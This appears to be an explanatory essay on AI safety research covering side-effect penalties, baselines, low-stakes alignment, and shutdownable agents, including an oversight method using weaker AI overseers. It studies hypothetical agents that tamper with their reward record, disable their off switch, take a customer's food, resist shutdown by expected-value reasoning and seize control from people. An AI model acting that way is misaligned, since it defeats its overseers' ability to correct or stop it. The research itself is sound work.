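A designer can fix this by adding a variable to the state that is 1 if the robot owes Ann the ladder and 0 otherwise. The reward on Friday then depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov. The same method works for any history-dependent objective if the state records enough of the past, and a short record is often enough. Pitis's procrastinating agent needed only a clock, or one running number for each aim.

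Recording the past has drawbacks. Twenty possible promises, each either outstanding or not, give over a million combinations, and an agent that learns by trial and error may never encounter most of them. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history partly for this reason. The designer also has to decide in advance what to record. If the robot stores only promises about ladders, it will treat a promise about a drill as if nobody had made it.

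The robot can also gain by tampering with the record. If the reward depends on the stored item and the robot can reset that item to 0, it does better by deleting the promise than by keeping it, because it can then lend the ladder to Ben and collect the full 6.

### Three penalties for side effects

Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone. If the task is to carry a box across a room, the reward may not mention the vase in the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

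r(st, at) − βd(st+1; s′t+1).

Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Older methods penalised an agent for losing the ability to return to its starting state. Once it has taken one irreversible step, such a penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. This is useless for an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

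d = (1/n) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all n possible states x. R(s; x) is close to 1 if the agent can get from s to x quickly and 0 if it can't get there. Suppose there are 100 states and travel time doesn't matter. If pushing a box into a corner makes 60 of them unreachable and pushing it sideways makes 10 unreachable, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.1. The older measure would give 1 in both cases.

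Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it isn't trying to maximise. Let Qi(s, a) be the most it could expect to earn from extra reward i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The agent maximises

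R(s, a) − λ Σ|Qi(s, a) − Qi(s, ∅)| / ΣQi(s, ∅).

Suppose three extra rewards are worth 10, 8 and 2 if the agent does nothing and 10, 2 and 5 if it acts. The changes add up to 9 and the values after doing nothing add up to 20, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 9/20, or about 0.3. The penalty is designed to count the increase from 2 to 5 as well as the decrease from 8 to 2, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage that.

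Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They add a reward for being able to complete an unknown later task:

raux(s) = βD(s) Σ F(i)Vi(s).

F(i) is the probability of task i, Vi(s) is how well the agent could do that task starting from s, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer do the task of putting flowers in it.

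This reward can give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Suppose a dish of sushi is moving along a conveyor belt towards a customer. If the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't do any later task that involves it. If the agent takes the sushi off the belt, it can do such a task with a value of, say, 0.9, so it has an incentive to take the customer's food.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the actual state s with the state s′ that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. If the environment is deterministic, a later task counts for the smaller of Vi(s) and Vi(s′). The sushi would have been eaten if the agent had done nothing, so Vi(s′) is 0 and the agent gains nothing by taking the sushi.

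### Compared with what?

All three methods depend on the choice of baseline, and each baseline can fail in its own way.

| Baseline | Where researchers used it | What the agent has to remember | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Older reversibility methods | The starting state | Blocks changes by other people |
| Inaction from the start | Future tasks, some versions of relative reachability | The starting state and the time elapsed | Undoes its own good effects |
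| Inaction from the last step | Attainable utility preservation, stepwise relative reachability | Nothing | Ignores harm already under way |

An agent that compares the world with its starting state treats every irreversible change as a loss, whoever caused it, and may take the sushi to prevent one. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted avoids this but creates a different problem. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall and break, and the agent gets a one-time reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every later step because the vase is intact. It can end the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

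If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing at the last step, the agent has no reason to put the vase back, because the baseline is updated at every step. The objective also doesn't depend on history, since the current state and action determine the penalty. But if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so the baseline then includes its destruction. To catch such cases, researchers let the agent simulate what would follow from each action if it then did nothing.

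The simulation still isn't enough in an example from Krakovna and colleagues. The agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over and break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the last-step baseline, the agent is penalized for the expected damage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. An agent that compares the world with inaction from the start has a reason to close the door, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

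Looking back helps here, but the same baseline also gave the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing that problem through the task reward. If the agent earns a reward at every step when the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it loses all the later rewards by putting the vase back. This fix is additive, because it credits the benefit of the rescue to the periods in which the vase survives.

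Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. If the baseline is that crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect.

### From small grids to coding agents

The researchers tested these penalties between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode in four of the tests by Krakovna and colleagues. In the sushi test, the unwanted act was taking the dish. In the other three, it was a side effect of the agent's task.

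| What the researchers added to the task reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction from the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The reward for reversibility failed whenever the task required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin. The exact version of the future-tasks method with a baseline made no mistakes, but it ran out of memory when the researchers added a third box and coin. The neural network handled the larger world, with about one side effect per episode.

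Turner and colleagues' full method behaved well in all five gridworlds they used. A version that compared the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted put a rescued vase back on the belt. A version that penalised only decreases in what the agent could achieve disabled its off switch. The extra rewards were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. This suggests that actions which damage one goal often damage many others, at least in worlds this small.

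In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues found that the last-step baseline worked best overall. Two years later, the door example led them to recommend inaction from the start as the baseline instead. Neither baseline covers every case. The gridworlds show clearly which behaviour each objective favours, but they are too simple to show how well a penalty would work in a house or an office.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on this work with a method for supervising AI agents. The paper lists three limits of attainable utility preservation: the agent has to work out how well it could pursue every extra goal, there is no principled way to choose λ, and there is no guarantee on how often violations will occur. In the new method, a group of overseers, such as weaker AI models, scores each action the agent might take. The penalty is the total difference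 between an action's scores and those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing.

The weight of the penalty changes with experience:

λt+1 = λt + η(ℓt − α).

In the simplest case, ℓt is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable rate of violations, and η sets the size of the adjustments to λ. If α is 5 per cent, a single violation raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. The agent may therefore choose differently in the same state, depending on its record. This objective depends on the past only through λ, so the agent needs to store just that one number.

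Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations stays within the target if the cautious default is safe enough. In their tests on programming problems and text-based games, the actual rates closely matched the targets. On the programming problems, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. A limit on the average rate is reassuring if every violation is minor, but a rate of 5 per cent is far too high if one violation in a thousand destroys something irreplaceable.

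### When no single decision matters much

*Low-stakes alignment*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes when averages are enough. A situation is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care instead about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano uses this case to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of preventing rare but disastrous failures.

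Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, each worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. At some point it starts making mistakes, and people notice and retrain it 100 decisions later. If the total value is the sum of the values of the decisions, and the mistakes have no lasting effects, they reduce the total by at most 1 per cent of its maximum.

That result needs both assumptions. As in the ten-period example, a single mistake can wipe out most of the total if we multiply the values instead of adding them, or if the damage is permanent. Strict additivity isn't necessary, since an average over decisions would also work. But the result fails if a small group of decisions can determine the worth of the rest, either through its effects or through the way we value the whole.

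Slow damage can also make the low-stakes assumption false. Suppose each mistake permanently lowers the value of every later decision by 0.001. One early mistake then reduces the total value by about 11 units out of 10,000, which seems small. A hundred early mistakes reduce it by about 1,090 units, or 11 per cent, before anyone retrains the system. To check that stakes are low, we therefore have to consider all the decisions the system makes before people can correct it.

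Retraining uses a record of past mistakes, but this doesn't make the objective history-dependent. People use the record to learn how the system behaves, and they can still judge its future decisions by the same additive objective. When stakes are high, however, people may have no chance to correct the system after its first serious mistake.

### Preferences about more than the outcome

In the 2021 essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes contrasts preferences over future states with other kinds of preferences. An agent that cares only about the state of the world in the distant future has a reason to resist anyone who might change its plans. Byrnes suggests that an agent could also care about what happens along the way, for example by preferring that humans remain in control.

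An agent that cares only about the final state follows the last-period rule from the ten-period example. If it can reach a final state worth 12 by taking control from people at the start, or one worth 10 by leaving them in control, it takes control. Now suppose its objective also adds 1 for each period in which people are in control. Leaving them in control for all ten periods is then worth 20, and taking control is still worth 12, so the agent leaves them in control. It now cares about the whole history, but its objective is still a sum and doesn't look back.

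Summing human control over periods may still let the agent take control. If taking it for one period would prevent somebody else from taking it for five, the agent gains four periods of human control by doing so. Someone who wants the agent never to take control, even to preserve more human control later, needs a rule against it. That rule isn't a sum over periods, but it doesn't require memory, since it applies to whatever the agent is about to do. Other preferences do require memory, such as wanting the agent to give back control it borrowed earlier.

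In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley proposes a different alternative to summing value over time. He suggests training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where the length is the time until somebody shuts the agent down. Such an agent can prefer making five tools before a Tuesday shutdown to making three, but it has no preference between being shut down on Tuesday and on Friday.

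Suppose an agent creates 1 unit of value per step. It has a 50 per cent chance of being shut down after one step and otherwise runs for ten. It can give up 1 unit to reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10 per cent. An agent that maximises the expected sum resists, because it expects 8.1 units if it resists and 5.5 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. If it runs for one step, resisting leaves it with 0 units instead of 1. If it runs for ten, resisting leaves it with 9 instead of 10. Resisting is worse in both cases, so it doesn't resist.

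This objective doesn't look back. When the agent compares histories of the same length, it can add up value in the ordinary way, and their shared past doesn't affect the comparison. Thornley instead gives up completeness, the condition that any two histories can be ranked against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals that can't be compared, so no single reward could represent such an agent's preferences. Such preferences would also be unreasonable as an account of what is good for humanity, since a flourishing future may be better than an early end. Thornley offers them as a way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown, and whether training can reliably produce them is a separate question.

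### Would penalties be needed if we knew what people value?

The researchers who designed side-effect penalties mostly present them as protection against a mistaken objective. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who give an agent a reward function, watch what it does and then correct the reward. If the agent has already broken expensive factory equipment, the correction comes too late. They loosely describe λ, the weight on the penalty, as how wrong the designers think the reward might be. Skalse and Abate likewise say that work on side effects can be seen as a way to make agents more robust to badly specified rewards.

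We can test this by supposing that the designers know what people value, and that it is additive. A shortcut through a room saves time worth 1 but breaks a vase that would have given a family 0.1 units of enjoyment a day for 100 days. An agent with the complete sum compares the gain of 1 with the loss of 10 and walks around the vase, without needing a penalty or a baseline. If the designers leave the vase out of the sum, the agent breaks it. A penalty of 2 for irreversible changes would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from crushing an empty carton that nobody wants.

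The penalty improves as it includes more information about values. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. With enough feedback, the agent would protect the vase and ignore the carton, and the penalty would resemble the part of the sum that the designers left out.

Without its baseline, the future-tasks method is close to an additive objective. It adds the value of the current task to the expected value of a later one that nobody has specified yet, much as the planner who preserved the valley did. The baseline corrects for a gap in the agent's knowledge. Without the baseline, the agent takes the sushi because its objective counts possible later tasks but not the customer's lunch. If the objective included the lunch, the agent might have no reason to interfere.

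The promise tests the opposite case, where the designers' values depend on the past. If either neighbour would return the ladder on Saturday, lending it to Ben leaves every later state as reachable as lending it to Ann does, so relative reachability gives no reason to keep the promise. Random extra goals are unlikely to help either, because the penalties protect what an agent can still do later, and breaking a promise need not change that.

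Both tests support the claim that these penalties make up for missing knowledge of human values, and do little for someone whose values aren't additive. Responsibility may be an exception. Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline to filter out bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause, and some people would want that distinction even if they knew the value of everything involved. Suppose the wind is rising and an agent could close an open door, losing 3 units of value to save a vase worth 2. An agent that adds up gains and losses leaves the door open. Many people would agree if a stranger had opened it, but would expect the agent to go back and close it if the agent had opened it.
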